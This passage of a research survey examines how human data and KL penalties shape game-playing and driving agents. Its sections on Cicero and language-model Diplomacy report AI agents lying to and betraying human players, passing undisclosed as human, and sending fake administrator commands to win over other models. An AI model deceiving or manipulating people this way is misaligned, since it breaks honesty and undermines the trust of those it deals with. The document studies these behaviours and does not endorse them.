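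### Half an hour of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues started all their driving agents from random weights, so the effect of a penalty can be measured separately from that of human starting weights. One group trained with a KL penalty toward an imitation policy, and the other trained without it. Both trained for 20 billion simulated steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving, with the same reward and otherwise identical settings. For the main comparison, the imitation policy had learned from 200 recorded nine-second trips, or 30 minutes in total.

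The penalty used D(τ ‖ π), the direction that better preserves the variety of human behavior. The researchers then placed each agent in 10,000 new traffic scenes. In most tests, every other road user repeated its recorded movements.

| Measure | No penalty | Penalty, 30 minutes of data |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions with recorded traffic | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| All collisions with recorded traffic | 2.7% | 2.0% |
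| Left the road, with recorded traffic | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Arrived without a collision or leaving the road | 96.7% | 96.8% |
| Collisions among copies of the agent | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Average distance from the human driver's position | 14.1 m | 5.9 m |

The penalty cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, but the agents left the road more often, and the share of fully successful trips hardly changed. Agents trained with the penalty also collided less often when driving among copies of themselves, where any shared convention should have been enough to avoid collisions. Some of the improvement therefore came from more careful driving in general rather than a better fit with human traffic.

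The remaining at-fault collisions were also milder. The penalty reduced the share that changed the agent's velocity by more than 15 miles per hour from 23.3 percent to 2.0 percent. The risk of serious injury rises substantially at that level.

Speed was the main difference in driving style. The agents without the penalty finished a trip in 38 steps on average, or 3.8 seconds, and the agents with it took 64. Training discounts rewards by 1 percent for every step of delay, so arriving after 38 steps earns about 0.68 of the undiscounted reward, and arriving after 64 steps earns about 0.53. Driving at a human pace therefore lowers the reward by about 0.15 of its undiscounted value, and without the penalty nothing in training offsets that loss. The agents without the penalty followed roughly the right path but were far ahead of the human driver, so most of the distance between their positions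 was along the direction of travel.

Cornelisse and colleagues also tracked the KL divergence from the imitation policy during training. It rose steadily without the penalty and stayed low with it, although both groups learned to reach their destinations about equally well. The agents did not start from weights trained on human data, so the rise shows that reward alone can lead a competent agent increasingly far from human behavior. The low divergence with the penalty is less surprising, since the penalty measures that same divergence. The distances and travel times are better evidence that the driving became more human.

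Recorded traffic cannot react to the agent, which probably exaggerates the benefit of the penalty. The other drivers in the recording slowed down or left gaps for a human driver who arrived at a particular moment. An agent that keeps the human's pace finds those gaps, while one that arrives three seconds early may hit a car whose real driver would have braked.

A test with reactive traffic supports this concern. The researchers picked the 200 scenes in which the recorded car's path crossed those of others most often. With recorded traffic, at-fault collisions occurred in 4.9 percent of runs without the penalty and 2.6 percent with it. When the other vehicles followed a simple rule for keeping a safe distance, the rates were 3.8 and 2.8 percent, and the shares of fully successful trips differed by at most half a point. An agent with an anchor trained on three hours of driving had at-fault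 collisions in 3.6 percent of runs in this test, about as many as the agent without a penalty. The rule-following cars stay in the middle of their lane and brake for the car ahead, so they are poor substitutes for human drivers in other ways.

Using more than 30 minutes of human driving data made little difference. In the large test with recorded traffic, the at-fault collision rate was 1.4 percent with 10 minutes of data, 0.7 percent with 30 minutes, 0.6 percent with three hours and 0.8 percent with 30 hours. The anchor also did not have to drive well. The policy trained on 30 minutes of data completed only 37 percent of trips safely on its own, while the agent trained with it as an anchor completed almost 97 percent safely. The agent learned to drive from reward, and the anchor mostly shaped its pace and manner.

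The variety of training scenes had a larger effect than the anchor. Without a penalty, training on 50,000 scenes instead of 10 reduced the rate of at-fault collisions from 46.2 percent to 4.9 percent in the 200 difficult scenes with recorded traffic.

Agents trained against recorded traffic, without self-play, had at-fault collisions in 0.2 to 0.3 percent of tests with recorded traffic and 0.8 to 1.2 percent of tests with copies of themselves. Like BRBot, they had become very good at dealing with the one kind of partner they had trained with.

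### An anchor trained on far more driving

*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger anchor, a model trained on the full collection of Waymo recordings. The anchor receives the whole traffic scene as input, while the agent it guides receives only its surroundings. On a standard realism score that compares simulated and recorded traffic, self-play with an ordinary reward scored 0.710. A penalty for departing from a small imitation policy raised this to 0.716, and the large anchor raised it to 0.741.

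Chang and colleagues added two human signals, a KL penalty and a reward for actions that the anchor considers likely. The two sound similar, but the KL divergence can be written as

D(π ‖ τ) = −Σ π(a) log τ(a) − H(π),

where H(π) is the entropy of the agent's policy, a measure of how varied its choices are. The reward for likely actions covers only the first term. If 60 percent of drivers turn left at a junction and 40 percent turn right, an agent earns the most from that reward by always turning left. The KL penalty is zero only when the agent turns left 60 percent of the time.

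The results support this. Adding a reward for likely actions to the goal reward lowered realism slightly, from 0.70 to 0.69. Adding the KL penalty instead raised it to 0.73 and kept the agent much closer to the recorded paths. An agent trained with a much smaller anchor also scored 0.73, even though that anchor scored only 0.64 itself. As in the study with 30 minutes of data, a weak model of people was good enough to guide an agent that learned its skill from reward.

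The realism score is itself biased toward the recordings. In one scene, the recorded car turned into a parking lot, while the agent stayed on the road and drove straight on. The agent received a low score, although a person might well have done the same. During training in the main experiment, pedestrians and cyclists followed their recorded paths, so even the agents without an anchor learned in partly human traffic.

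### Human stand-ins for Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players, who can see everyone's cards except their own. They can give each other a limited number of hints, each naming a color or a number. The team tries to play the cards of each color in order, for a maximum of 25 points. In the version researchers use, three mistakes end the game with a score of zero. Experienced players use conventions to convey more with each hint. For example, if a team agrees that pointing out a single card means "play it now", a newcomer who takes the hint literally will hold on to the card.

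In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) set out to build artificial Hanabi partners that play like people, so that other researchers could test their agents cheaply. They trained imitation policies on 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, where the players share a large family of conventions. They then trained these policies further by self-play, with a KL penalty toward the imitation policy.

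The imitation policies were fragile, especially with three players. When playing with copies of themselves, they scored zero in 70.92 percent of three-player games, compared with 0.27 percent after reinforcement learning with the penalty. The average score rose from about 6 to about 21 points, close to the human average of 22.9. The imitation policies probably failed because a small mistake led to a situation missing from the human games, where they made further mistakes.

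This improvement shows what reinforcement learning can add to imitation while keeping most human habits, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty because the imitation policies were trained without reinforcement learning.

The finished agents lost only a little of their resemblance to people. In two-player games, they chose the human's action in 63 percent of test positions, compared with 67 percent for the imitation policies. In three-player games, the rate fell from 51 to 44 percent. The agents gave hints about as often as people did and knew roughly as much about the cards they played. They also worked well with the original imitation policies, which suggests they had kept many of the same conventions.

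In a separate test, Dizdarević and colleagues removed the penalty by setting λ to zero and changed nothing else. They trained two agents this way from the same starting weights as the finished agents. The two agents soon played badly even with copies of themselves, then improved slowly but did not fully recover. They also did much worse with the imitation policies and the finished agents than those policies and agents did with each other.

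Dizdarević and colleagues note that the collapse does not happen with some other training settings, but they kept the original ones for a direct comparison. The agents without a penalty were also weak players in general, so unfamiliar conventions can't fully explain their poor results with others. A fairer comparison would use the best settings for each version.

In all the penalty experiments described here, researchers chose the human data, froze the anchor and set λ in advance. Their results therefore apply to human behavior that training keeps enforcing. The evidence on whether such behavior survives without the penalty comes from DNVI and the Hanabi agents with λ at zero, which both moved away from their human starting point.

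Dizdarević and colleagues then used the finished humanlike agents as partners for other agents, whose developers could use at most 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player human games. The table gives the average score with the humanlike partners and the error in predicting human actions, where a lower error is better.

| Agent | Human games used | Score, two players | Score, three players | Prediction error, two players |
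|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | No | 21.0 | – | 1.33 |
| Best response to an imitation policy | Yes | 19.4 | 11.9 | 10.82 |
| Imitation, then training with a KL penalty | Yes | 12.8 | 14.0 | 0.96 |
| Self-play from scratch | No | 10.2 | 6.3 | 12.60 |
| Imitation only | Yes | 2.1 | 3.3 | 0.86 |

The pure imitation policy predicted human actions best but was the worst partner. It had learned common human moves from a small number of games but couldn't get through a whole game without disaster. The best response to an imitation policy predicted human actions very badly but worked well with humanlike partners in two-player games. It had learned how to respond to a partner that plays like a person, without playing that way itself.

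Off-belief learning did best in two-player Hanabi although it used no human data. This method trains an agent to rely on what actions and hints reveal, so that it does not build private conventions with its own copies that a new partner would not understand. In Hanabi, an agent can therefore avoid DORA's trouble with unfamiliar partners without first learning human conventions. Bakhtin and colleagues note that methods without human data have had some success in simplified settings but have not yet competed with people in large cooperative environments such as Diplomacy.

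With three players, the agent trained with a KL penalty was the best partner among the agents that had trained on the game, and it scored more than twice as high as the agent trained by self-play from scratch. However, the stand-ins for human players in this test had learned by the same method, from a much larger set of games. Their conventions come from one online community, and they may have picked up some habits in self-play that the community's players don't share. Dizdarević and colleagues say that games with people would be the ultimate test of how human the stand-ins are.

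## Matches and partnerships with people

Testing agents in games with people avoids the weaknesses of using stand-ins for human players. But each game takes hours, so the samples are small and luck strongly affects the scores. Most of the evidence comes from Diplomacy, where Meta's researchers entered several agents into seven-player games. In Hanabi, researchers also asked people what they thought of their artificial partners.

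### Diplomacy without messages

SearchBot is a useful baseline because it involved no reinforcement learning, only a one-turn search added to networks trained on human games. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reports on 116 games that it played anonymously on webDiplomacy. Its average score was 26.6 percent, with a standard error of 3.2 points, compared with an even share of 14.3 percent among seven players. The site's rating system ranked it 17th of 901 no-press players. The team fixed bugs and updated the model during the three months of play, so the results combine several versions of the agent.

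Anonymous opponents had little chance to study SearchBot's weaknesses, so Gray and colleagues invited the top two players from the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention to play repeatedly against six copies of the same agent. In 35 games against each agent, the experts averaged scores of 39.1 percent against DipNet, 22.5 percent against SearchBot's imitation network without search, and 5.7 percent against SearchBot itself. Against SearchBot, they scored only when playing France.

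Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion, commented on a few of the website games. He thought SearchBot looked human in a game it played badly, "just like most human players: rubbish at Italy". In another game, he called its attempt to block a province "a very computer move". The attempt works nine times in ten and is a disaster the tenth time, a risk people seldom take. SearchBot, which runs a short search over a human-trained network, thus played somewhat unlike a human even without reinforcement learning.

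Bakhtin and colleagues tested Diplodocus in a tournament of 200 no-press games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent. The players knew that an agent was present but not which player it was, and the organizers paid them by the hour to give them less reason to collude. Four agents played 50 games each. They were the two versions of Diplodocus, trained with a penalty for departing from human play; BRBot, trained against the imitation policy; and DORA, trained from scratch.

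| Participant | Rank | Elo | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 181 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| Highest-ranked person | 2 | 162 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 152 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 119 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | −20 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

The ranks cover the 43 participants, including the agents, who played at least five games. The Elo ratings account for the strength of the opponents and the country each player had. Two people had higher average scores than either version of Diplodocus, but one played two games and the other only one.

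The margins, each one standard error, are wide. Diplodocus-High led BRBot by 4 points, but the standard error of that difference is nearly 6 points. Bakhtin and colleagues say that the tournament neither clearly separates Diplodocus from BRBot nor proves it better than the best people. Diplodocus-High's 14-point lead over DORA is almost three times the standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The tournament is therefore good evidence that human data helps an agent in games with people, but weak evidence that a penalty works better than training against an imitation policy. The tests among agents, in which Diplodocus-High led BRBot by 10 points with much smaller errors, support the penalty more strongly.

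DORA, which was trained without any human games, scored close to an even share, about as well as the average participant. That is respectable but far below its results in the two-player variant.

The contractor who ran the games mistakenly ended many of the first 80 or so too early, which may have shifted the scores. Each game was supposed to end at random, with a 20 percent chance in each game year from 1909 to 1912 and a 40 percent chance in each year from 1913 on. The agents had trained on this schedule, and shorter games favor players who gain centers quickly. However, there is no obvious reason why the mistake would favor Diplodocus over BRBot.

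Diplodocus's average score was almost the same as SearchBot's average on the website, but the two agents played different people under different time limits and mostly different scoring rules. In the mixed population of agents described earlier, SearchBot scored 7 percent, about a quarter of Diplodocus's score.

### What the experts thought of the agents

The three experts judged anonymized games by these agents. Each expert received seven tournament games per agent, one for each country, and no two experts saw the same games.

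| Question | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest agent | Diplodocus-Low | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-Low |
| Most human agent | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-Low |
| Preferred partner | Diplodocus-Low | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-Low |

The experts chose a version of Diplodocus in all nine answers. If they had chosen at random among the four agents, all three would have picked a version of Diplodocus on a given question one time in eight. Two of them gave the same answer to every question, so their view of an agent's strength may have influenced whether they found it human. The first expert called Diplodocus-Low's play "exceptional" and the second called it "very weak", perhaps because seven games are too few to average out luck.

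In their written comments, which are more informative than the votes, all three experts criticized how DORA handled other players. It attacked too many neighbors at once, and it seemed not to expect people to take revenge when they could have done better by not retaliating. DORA had trained only with copies of itself, so it had no experience of players who hold grudges.

Training against a model of people taught BRBot to expect human moves, but not to cooperate as people do. The first expert said it hyperactively signaled to every other player that it wanted to work with them, which amounts to signaling nothing. The others complained of random or nonsensical support orders. In Hanabi, too, such training did not teach the agent to act as people would.

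The third expert thought Diplodocus-Low signaled alliances "in very human ways", with well-chosen support orders and builds, but also made stronger moves than a person would find. Most criticisms of Diplodocus concerned relationships that last several turns. Diplodocus-Low seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn, and Diplodocus-High kept offering an alliance to players who had turned it down. Both agents search only one turn ahead. They kept some human conventions for coordinating orders but treated partners in a less human way over time.

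### How Cicero plans and talks

Cicero plays the full game of Diplomacy, in which players exchange private messages. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes its two main parts, a planning module that chooses orders and a dialogue model that writes messages. The planning module controls the dialogue model through *intents*, which are sets of planned orders for Cicero and the player it is writing to. For example, if the intent is for Cicero to move into Bulgaria with the other player's support, the dialogue model may write a message asking for that support.

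The dialogue model began as a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, trained on internet text. Meta then trained it to predict messages from 40,408 human games, which contained almost 13 million messages. This training did not use reinforcement learning.

To learn how messages relate to intents, the dialogue model needed examples of both, but players do not record their intentions, and their final orders may contradict what they wrote. Meta therefore trained a second model to infer the planned orders from a conversation. This second model learned only from turns in which the players had probably been truthful, because Meta removed the 5 percent of turns most likely to provoke a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022, *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*). Meta then used it to label all the messages. The labels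 usually followed the wording, so a promise of support was labelled "support" even if the player then attacked. The dialogue model learned from these labels to write messages that agree with the intent it receives, even though some of its examples were lies.

Meta trained a policy and a value network for planning through self-play reinforcement learning, using a version of piKL whose anchor policy stayed fixed throughout. The self-play games had no messages because simulating conversations would have taken too much computation. Instead, the anchor predicted the orders of all players together. In the human games, two allies often gave matching orders after talking, and the anchor reproduced such matches without the conversations.

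Human data also entered the planning during a game. For each opponent, Cicero began with an imitation policy that took the conversation into account, and then used DiL-piKL to adjust the prediction toward orders that would benefit that player. If Italy promised support but stood to gain a great deal by attacking, the prediction shifted toward an attack. Cicero then chose its own action a by maximizing

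u(a) + λ log τ(a),

where u(a) is the expected score and τ(a) is the probability that the imitation policy gives the action after the conversation so far. With λ at 0.003 and scores from 0 to 1, an action that is ten times less likely for a person must be worth about 0.7 percentage points more. The human influence on Cicero's own orders was therefore weak, though stronger than in most of Diplodocus's moves, where λ was 0.0001.

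Cicero replanned whenever it sent or received a message. It ran candidate messages through several filters, including 16 classifiers trained to recognize nonsense. According to Brown and colleagues, these classifiers rejected 53 percent of the candidates in the tournament games. Another filter removed messages that would lower Cicero's expected score, for example by warning a player of an attack.

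Intents made the messages fit Cicero's plans better. In 126 test situations, experts found 93 percent of messages consistent with the plan, compared with 76 percent for a language model that received neither intents nor the state of the game. The experts rated 37 percent of messages as particularly high quality, compared with 21 percent for that model.

Cicero's human style of writing provides little evidence about what survives reinforcement learning, because its dialogue model was not trained with it. The search prior of the 2016 AlphaGo provides little evidence for the same reason.

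### Playing against Cicero

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people. Its average score was 25.8 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five.

Meta did not tell the league's players that an AI was taking part, although the website has a general notice about AI research. One reason was to see whether Cicero could pass as human. Brown and colleagues also feared that people would treat it differently if they knew. In earlier no-press experiments, several players said they tried to find the agent so they could attack it, but they often could not tell it from the other players.

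No message sent during the 40 games suggested that a player thought Cicero was a machine. After a game, one player mentioned that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot. The pace of play probably helped Cicero avoid suspicion, because players had only five minutes to negotiate each turn. Cicero sometimes contradicted its plans or misdescribed the board, but people in a hurry make similar mistakes.

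Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested Cicero with people who knew they would meet it. They ran 24 games with two to four people each, and copies of Cicero filled the remaining places. After each turn, the players guessed which opponents were bots. The researchers scored the guesses by F-score, which combines the share of bots that players identified with the share of their accusations that were right. The score rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end, and reached 0.77 even among people playing Cicero for the first time. The researchers conclude that people can reliably identify Cicero once they know such agents exist.

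The final figure alone does not show that people could tell Cicero apart from other players. Cicero held 99 of the 168 places, so about two-thirds of each person's opponents were bots. A player who accused every opponent of being a bot would find all the bots and be right about two-thirds of the time, for an F-score of about 0.8.

How people treated Cicero is better evidence. They marked 14.4 percent of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1 percent of messages from other people. They also admitted to lying in about 5 percent of their messages to Cicero, but only 2 percent of their messages to one another. Players probably had some idea which players were human, although they may also have been more suspicious of Cicero because it was usually ahead.

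Copies of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. They would have won about 14 if all the players had been equally skilled, because they held more than half of the places. The number of centers is a fairer comparison, and Cicero finished with more on average than people did with each of the seven countries. The averages were 6.9 for Cicero and 1.1 for people as Turkey, and 4.1 and 3.9 as Italy.

Most of Cicero's advantage seems to come from its orders. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, only three of which could send messages. The best form of communication added about 0.2 supply centers, which could be due to chance, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. But a silent player might have much more trouble finding allies among people.

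Cicero was also less persuasive than people. The researchers recorded each player's planned orders before the negotiations and counted an attempt at persuasion as successful when the player adopted a suggestion that had not been in the plan. People succeeded in 21.1 percent of their attempts to persuade other people, and Cicero in 10.9 percent. Part of the gap may be due to players distrusting Cicero because they knew it was a bot.

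### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled Cicero's dialogue to make it "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, a member of the team, said that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab". Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) read the game records and disagreed, calling Cicero "an expert liar" in *AI Deception*.

In Park and colleagues' main example, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea, and reported to Germany once England believed the promise. Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind cannot explain the promise, because Cicero made it after planning the attack. In another game, Cicero broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia and explained that it had expected Russia to attack first.

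In Park and colleagues' third example, a technical failure kept Cicero offline for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues suggest that the lie may have helped Cicero by making it seem human. But Cicero probably gave this answer simply because its dialogue model had learned from people, who do take phone calls.

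Part of the disagreement is about what counts as deception. Meta tried to make each message agree with the order that Cicero planned at the time. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. A system can meet this definition through a pattern of behavior and its effects, without having beliefs or intentions. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) similarly classifies the system by what it leads others to accept. It attributes Cicero's deception to the pursuit of a goal in a game that punishes players for revealing hostile plans.

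Cicero's design left several ways for false beliefs to arise without a command to lie:

- Only the orders for the current turn came from the planning module. The orders for later turns in an intent came from a model that imitates people, so a promise about next year did not rest on a plan to keep it.
- Each new message could change the plan, and Cicero had no obligation to tell a player that an earlier promise no longer held.
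- The filter for harmful messages removed honest warnings of an attack, while friendly messages to the same player could still go out.

These gaps could explain many of the betrayals, though the game records alone do not show which of them produced the promise to England.

Park and colleagues chose striking examples, which show that Cicero deceived people but not how often. Wongkamjan and colleagues estimated the frequency with a program that extracts promised moves from messages and checks them against the players' orders. It flagged a broken commitment in 0.76 percent of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5 percent of people's messages to one another. But only about half of the flagged messages in a test sample were broken commitments, and the program cannot detect a false offer of alliance that mentions no specific move.

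Cicero wrote about twice as many messages per game as a person did. The study's totals work out to about 1.3 broken commitments per game for Cicero and 1.4 for each human player, so Cicero broke fewer commitments per message but about as many per game.

People were poor judges of honesty. They suspected lies from Cicero twice as often as from each other, although it broke fewer commitments per message. They marked 162 of each other's messages as lies but caught only five of the 45 that senders had admitted were lies, compared with about three if they had marked messages at random.

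An agent that plays like a person does not necessarily behave well. In Diplomacy, where betrayal is an accepted part of the game, a perfect imitation of human players would lie and attack allies. Meta tied Cicero's messages to its current plans, which made it less like those players and, in that respect, more honest. The message about the girlfriend, by contrast, is exactly what a person might write, but it is false coming from Cicero. A penalty for leaving human play preserves bad habits as well as good ones, so designers who want only the good ones have to select the data or add other controls, as Meta did.

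### Diplomacy between language models

More recent agents use general language models to play Diplomacy directly. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built software that describes the board in text, lists the legal moves and lets any language model negotiate and give orders. Of the two earlier language-model agents they name, Richelieu learns through self-play and DipLLM needs little extra training. The models in their own experiments had no Diplomacy training and relied on general training and written instructions, without an anchor made from Diplomacy games.

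In the main test, each model played France against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. Larger models generally scored higher, but even the small ones could finish a game. Duffy and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o, identify the promises in eight games per model and judge whether the next orders kept them. The table shows the share of promises each model broke.

| Model | Promise to stay neutral | Promise not to attack | Promise of a joint attack | Promise of support |
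|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 19% | 60% | 66% |
| Qwen3 | 25% | 34% | 62% | 74% |
| Kimi K2 | 30% | 49% | 62% | 72% |
| Mistral Small | 23% | 29% | 78% | 76% |

Duffy and colleagues interpret this pattern as a sign that the models were beginning to understand how promises limit their strategy, because they broke the promises that would restrict them most. But some of these betrayals were probably mistakes. A player can stay neutral by doing nothing, while keeping a promise of support requires a precise order that matches the ally's move. Between 6 and 14 percent of the models' orders were invalid, and support orders were often among them. The judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise.

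These figures are also not comparable with Cicero's rate of less than 1 percent, which counts broken commitments per message, including messages that promise nothing. The language models had no human opponents, and they date from 2025, so stronger models may behave differently.

A separate experiment found a tactic that would probably not work on people. Duffy and colleagues set up a position in which every other country regarded Turkey as an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to win them over with a particular method. Mistral Small played all the other countries. Ordinary lies improved a relationship in 11 percent of cases, while fake commands from an administrator, telling the recipient to obey, did so in 31 percent. If agents like these trained by self-play, they could learn to rely on such commands, just as copies of DORA learned conventions that people did not share.

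*SPIN-Bench* (2025) found that more than 98 percent of the messages sent by several language models matched the models' stated objectives. Most of the models still lacked the flexibility of skilled human negotiators. The match also doesn't show that the models were honest, since a model can follow its stated objective by misleading someone. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) notes that much of this research focuses more on who wins than on how the models negotiate.

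### Hanabi partners that people disliked

In Hanabi, all players share one score, so a person has no strategic reason to distrust a partner. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, had people play one series of games with an agent trained by reinforcement learning and another with an agent that followed handwritten rules. The participants did not know which was which. The learned agent had been trained to play with partners it had never met.

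Siu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the scores, but people generally viewed the learned agent negatively. MIT's article about the study, *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, reports that people found the agent unpredictable, unreliable and untrustworthy, even when the team scored well. An average score may not reflect the effort of working with a partner whose hints are hard to interpret. Handwritten rules may make an agent easier to understand, even if they do not make it a better player.

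The agents differed in almost every respect, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of human data. But it shows that a tournament result such as Diplodocus's is not enough to determine whether people would want to play with the agent again. The first Diplomacy expert made the same distinction, naming Diplodocus-High as both the most human agent and the least welcome partner.

A larger study, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), examined what predicts people's preferences. Its 241 participants played with agents that included a rule-based bot using common human conventions, a bot that made random legal moves, and three versions of off-belief learning, the method that did best with humanlike stand-ins in two-player Hanabi. Several measures taken without people, including how varied an agent's actions were and how well it played with other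 agents, predicted a person's preference better than the score the person and agent achieved together.

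## What game records, experts and probes of the networks show

Match rates and tournament scores are averages over mostly ordinary positions. Individual games show how far an agent can move from human play, and experts can explain what was unusual about its moves. Researchers have also searched the agents' networks for human ideas, and trained programs to steer superhuman agents into blunders that a beginner would avoid.

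### Move 37

AlphaGo played its most famous unhumanlike move on March 10, 2016, in its second game against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. On move 37 it placed a black stone on the fifth line from the right edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's stones on the fourth line. Players call this a shoulder hit, and they rarely play one so far from the edge because the opponent can answer by enclosing a wide strip of territory along the side.

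Lee spent 15 minutes replying to move 37, according to Bailey's *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (2017). DeepMind quotes him as saying that he had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine until he saw the move, which convinced him that AlphaGo was creative. But the move did not decide the game, since expert commentary cited in *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016) had Lee ahead for several stretches afterwards. He lost at move 211, after running short of time.

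After the match, Google put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. A Barbican Centre exhibit attributes the figure to AlphaGo's own calculations. Neither source explains the calculation, but the figure most likely comes from the imitation network, the part of AlphaGo that estimated what people would play. That network learned from games on an online server, so the estimate may not hold for top professionals.

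People can play a move that has a probability of 1 in 10,000. Google gave the same odds for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which led to his only win. A Go position can have about 300 legal moves. If nearly all of them have a probability of 1 in 10,000 each, people choose one of these unlikely moves about 3 percent of the time.

AlphaGo's search took its prior from the imitation network, which gave move 37 such a low probability that it steered the search away from the move. If all moves looked equally good, the search would first try move 37 after about 10,000 simulations. That doesn't take long on fast hardware. AlphaGo Zero later ran 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds, so 10,000 would take about 2.5 seconds at that rate.

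Suppose the search then finds that the move raises the chance of winning by one percentage point, a gain of 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1. With c = 1, the bonus for trying any other move has by then shrunk to about 0.01. The search therefore spends nearly all its next simulations on the new move, which becomes the most visited by the 20,000th simulation at the latest.

The values that outweighed the human prior came largely from self-play. For the version that played Lee, Silver and colleagues trained the value network on fast games that AlphaGo played against itself, and repeated the procedure several times. Move 37 is good evidence that search can override a human prior, but not that the prior had become less human, because the network that proposed moves still gave the move a very low probability.

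### Corner sequences and ladders

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, so its play shows how much of human Go a program can find by itself. Silver and colleagues searched the self-play games from its three-day training run for *joseki*, the standard corner sequences, and found five that are common in professional play.

Without any human data, the program learned human corner play and then moved beyond it. After 10 hours of training, its favorite corner sequence included a weak move. After 47 hours, it most often invaded the corner at the 3-3 point, the intersection of the third lines from two edges, and continued as professionals often do. Later it came to prefer a previously unknown variation.

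AlphaGo Zero's games at different stages of training resemble those of a person learning Go. After three hours, it captured stones greedily, much like a beginner. After 19 hours, it showed a grasp of territory, influence and which groups of stones can survive. After 70 hours, it played balanced games with several battles at once.

Ladders are an exception. In a ladder, one player repeatedly threatens to capture a fleeing group, which zigzags across the board. The group dies if it runs into the edge but usually escapes if it reaches a friendly stone. Human beginners learn ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in its training. The Economist's *The latest AI can work things out without being taught* explains that people quickly extrapolate the repeating pattern, while the program had to learn from semi-random experiments.

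The network's design probably contributed. Each layer combines information only from neighboring points, so information about a fleeing group in one corner must pass through many layers before it can affect the evaluation of a stone in the opposite corner. The smaller AlphaGo Zero network had 39 such layers in its main part, which is enough to cross the board, but they had to be trained to pass this information along. A person can follow the ladder's zigzag with a finger, so a person and the network can agree on most ladders and still work them out in very different ways.

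AlphaGo also developed new openings when its training started from human games. DeepMind (2017) described several novelties in AlphaGo's recent games, probably those of AlphaGo Master. The most noticeable was an early invasion at the 3-3 point. Conventional theory advised against this because it gains a small corner but gives the opponent a strong position facing the center. In another game, AlphaGo played six stones along the second line from the edge, where they gain little territory. DeepMind wrote that most players would reject this sequence instantly, but AlphaGo accepted the local loss to keep its opponent's stones apart.

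AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero both came to favor the 3-3 invasion, although only Master started by training on human games. The theory of two-player zero-sum games would lead us to expect this, since the quality of a move doesn't depend on how the player learned it. The two programs also shared a network design and learning algorithm, which could have led them to favor similar moves.

### AlphaStar's playing style

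Vinyals and colleagues claim that human data preserved a human habit in AlphaStar, their StarCraft II agent. Its interface let it select any set of units and aim more precisely than people can at places outside its camera view, but they write that it did not seem to exploit these extra abilities, "because of the human prior".

The explanation is plausible. People rarely make selections that are difficult with their controls, so the imitation policy gives such selections a low probability, and the penalty discourages the agent from making them. But in the statement cited as evidence, the professional player Dario Wünsch does not mention human data or how AlphaStar selected units.

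Wünsch wrote that AlphaStar was better than people in some respects and worse in others. When he did several things at once, it did not always notice all of them, which he found "more human-like" and connected to the limited camera view. He also wrote that the new restrictions made the agent feel very different from the one in an earlier show match.

That earlier agent had no camera limit and looser limits on its actions. In December 2018 it won all five games against Wünsch, who was not playing his usual race, and all five against another professional, Grzegorz Komincz. An early prototype with the camera limit then lost another game to Komincz. Much of what seemed human about the final AlphaStar may therefore have come from its interface.

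In the online games, the final AlphaStar averaged between 200 and 259 actions per minute, depending on its race, while human players averaged between 234 and 317. A program limited AlphaStar's actions, so these figures don't show how fast it would have played without a limit. SCC, a later StarCraft agent, acted much faster after reinforcement learning than before it, despite a penalty like AlphaStar's for departing from human play.

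People may also have recognized AlphaStar. DeepMind ended one round of online games early because the agent's account was no longer anonymous after 50 games, and it spread the final games over several accounts. Vinyals and colleagues do not say whether AlphaStar's style of play or something else revealed its identity.

The units that agents build give a rough picture of their strategies, though not of their timing or tactics. The imitation agent could build every unit in the game, and its strategy varied from one game to the next. During league training, the main agents' mix of units changed gradually, while the exploiters quickly tried many different mixes. Both kinds of agent started from the same weights, trained on human games, so the opponents an agent trains against can have a large effect on its strategy even when human data remains part of its training.

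### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

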